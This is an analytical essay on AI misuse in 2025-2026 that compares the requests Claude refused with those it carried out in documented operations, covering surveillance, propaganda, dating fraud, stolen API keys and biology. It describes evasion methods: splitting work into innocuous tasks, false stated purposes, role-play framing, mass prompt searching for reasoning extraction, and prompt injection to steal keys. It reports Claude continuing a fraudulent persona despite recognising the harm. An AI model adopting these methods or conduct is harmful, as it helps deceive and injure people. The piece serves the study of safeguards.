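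GTG-1002 got Claude to cooperate by lying about the purpose of the work, but that was probably easier than building the software it used to run a campaign against dozens of targets. Guru and colleagues compared the group with hundreds of other accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The group used 30 recognised attack techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its software connected Claude to standard security-testing tools and let it decide what to do next.

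### What got past Claude in 2026

Anthropic's next large set of cases covers operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six of them in enough detail to compare the requests Claude refused with those it carried out.

| Operation | What Claude refused | What got through | Known result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware for spying on Iranians | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | Work divided into small, harmless-looking tasks | Spyware and phishing pages, which Anthropic saw in testing but not in live use |
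| Chinese police surveillance | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | A revised request | Guidance naming ten private citizens for "control" |
| Guided rockets in Yemen | Many requests | Requests that hid the purpose, spread over many sessions | A test firing that apparently failed |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants | Stories based on anonymous sources | Daily broadcasts on a local radio station |
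| Iranian state surveillance | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Many requests for surveillance software | A browser extension that harvested people's identities |
| Fake dating profiles | Almost nothing | A system prompt that looked like ordinary role-play | Conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |

Claude was fairly good at refusing obviously malicious requests and much worse when each request looked ordinary. In the Iranian malware case, the same person tried both approaches, which makes the contrast more convincing. But Anthropic doesn't give a success rate for the divided tasks, so the size of the difference is unknown.

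Some refusals probably prevented harm even though the operation continued. The propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the propagandist switched to anonymous sources, and the station still broadcast propaganda.

In the Chinese police case, by contrast, Claude refused the first request but accepted a revised one and produced guidance on whom to intercept, summon for questioning or watch closely. Another account in the same group of operations got similar work from Claude over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly".

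The dating apps used more than 4,700 AI personas and told customers that everyone was human. No individual conversation revealed the fraud or the payments behind it. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character. Chowdhury and colleagues similarly found that small open models could detect a harmful request inside a role-play without refusing it.

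#### Systematic searching

Anthropic hides most of Claude's detailed reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training their own models on it. In the report's clearest example of systematic prompt crafting, an unauthorised laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract that reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

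Researchers use the same process of trying, scoring and revising. With this process, a low success rate may not be enough to protect a model. If only 12 of the 12,000 techniques had worked, a success rate of 0.1%, the laboratory could still have used those 12 as often as it liked.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations because the laboratories compete with it. It also reports that OpenAI has complained of similar campaigns since early 2025 and that Google published a tracker on them in 2026.

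#### The absence of Fable

Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these operations, except for one case of unauthorised training. This could mean their stronger safeguards worked, but Fable 5 was open to the public for only a little over two of the nine months covered because of its June release and suspension. Many of the operations had begun on older models before it existed.

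### What attackers can use instead

Someone whose request Claude refuses can run an open-weight model, download a copy whose refusals another person has removed, or buy stolen access.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that let a model run a series of hacking tools. Developers originally wrote them for red-teaming, but attackers now combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). API resellers sell access to commercial models.

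The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The frameworks also produce a lot of conspicuous network activity, which helps defenders detect them, although future versions may produce less.

#### Open and altered models

Open-weight models can now do much of this work. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites a safety evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro can exploit most of the flaws in its developer Moonshot's own test.

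Local models also keep working after a provider bans the attacker. A consultant used Claude to build a mass surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so Anthropic could stop the consultant from using Claude for development but could not stop the surveillance.

Less is known about how often attackers use altered models. Someone who runs one at home sends no requests to a provider, so no provider can count these users.

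#### Stolen and resold access

An attacker with stolen access may still need to craft prompts to get past a model's refusals. But using someone else's account removes most of the risk of being caught, because the activity appears under the name of the legitimate owner, who also pays for it.

A French-speaking hacktivist used Claude for a month entirely through stolen API keys, the codes that give a program access to a paid service. The hacktivist targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations and got into at least 14, which would probably have taken a team a few years ago. One data set contained about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

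Another group used prompt injection to steal API keys. It planted malicious instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then exposed keys for several providers' models. Within about four days, the group had tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies.

#### When the substitute is worse

Some attackers go to considerable trouble to reach the best models, which suggests they consider the alternatives worse. The group that stole the API keys tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased version of Claude, and all of them failed. Some of Storm-2139's customers paid for access to commercial services even though open image generators existed, presumably because they wanted better pictures or less work.

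In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The request came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

The platform's developer set it up to send more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer described the task as a way to reduce over-refusal. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

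In the other case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on avian influenza. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models mainly gave clerical help with analysis and study design. That is plausible given how far they were behind Anthropic's best models, though it is also a convenient conclusion for the company.

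The classifiers therefore reduced the help these scientists could get from Claude, but couldn't control other companies' models. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Their work could have led to better vaccines as well as more dangerous viruses, so a classifier couldn't have determined their intent.

### Does the help make a difference?

Even a successful jailbreak may not let someone do anything they couldn't already do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

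This trial is stronger evidence about practical ability than a written test, because a novice can have good instructions and still ruin an experiment. If the models in the trial answered freely and their answers didn't help novices complete the work, using jailbreaks to get more of those answers is unlikely to help novices much.

The result does not rule out a moderate effect. If the novices were divided into two equal groups and about half of each group completed a task, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 16 percentage points, so a real improvement of ten points could easily fail to reach significance.

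It also can't settle the question for later models. Anthropic reports that in its own tests, 2025 models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give the same assurance for its current models. A newer model might give better advice when an experiment fails, which is probably when novices need the most help, but only another trial could show whether this is enough.

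The trial also has little bearing on experts. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, some of whom apparently had access to the relevant laboratories and materials. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. An expert may gain mainly by saving time, which a test of whether novices can finish a task doesn't measure.

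### Why the public record is skewed

Most of the cases above come from Anthropic, which publishes unusually detailed accounts of misuse, so this isn't evidence that attackers prefer Claude. A provider can see only what happens on its own service, and many attackers use several. The dating-app company, for example, used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for suggested replies and pictures.

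Providers also often cannot see what happens after an operation leaves their service. Anthropic may see someone write malware or propaganda without learning who received it, so its reports are better evidence of what attackers asked for than of the harm they caused.

The attackers who get caught are probably not typical. Suppose 100 people misuse a model with crude prompts and another 100 with careful ones, and the provider catches 60 of the first group and five of the second. Over 90% of the known cases would then involve crude prompts, although half the attackers were careful. Anthropic recognises this problem in biology, where it considers openly malicious intent a sign that someone isn't very sophisticated.

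Providers then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes those in its September report as the most notable and novel, so these cases make ordinary misuse look more serious than it is. Guru and colleagues studied a much larger group of 832 banned accounts, but they included only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge better detection may have contributed to the increase.

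The number of people who gave up is also unknown. If a thousand people asked for help with malware, got a refusal and never tried again, the safeguards would have worked, but there would be no operation to investigate. Without knowing how many people tried, nobody can calculate a success rate from the 832 banned accounts.

Providers also look vigilant when they report attacks they stopped, and they have a reason to describe their models' contribution as small. Governments and outside researchers can check some of the claims. For example, a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic, and the investigators' work independently confirmed who was behind it.

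Research papers are skewed in a different way. Researchers get credit for publishing a new attack, while a criminal who publishes one may lose it when the provider fixes the weakness. Papers therefore contain a lot about optimised strings and automated searches, which are interesting to study and easy to measure. They contain much less about people who lie about their jobs or ask for a harmful program one harmless-looking piece at a time, although these methods appear repeatedly in the cases that providers have caught.
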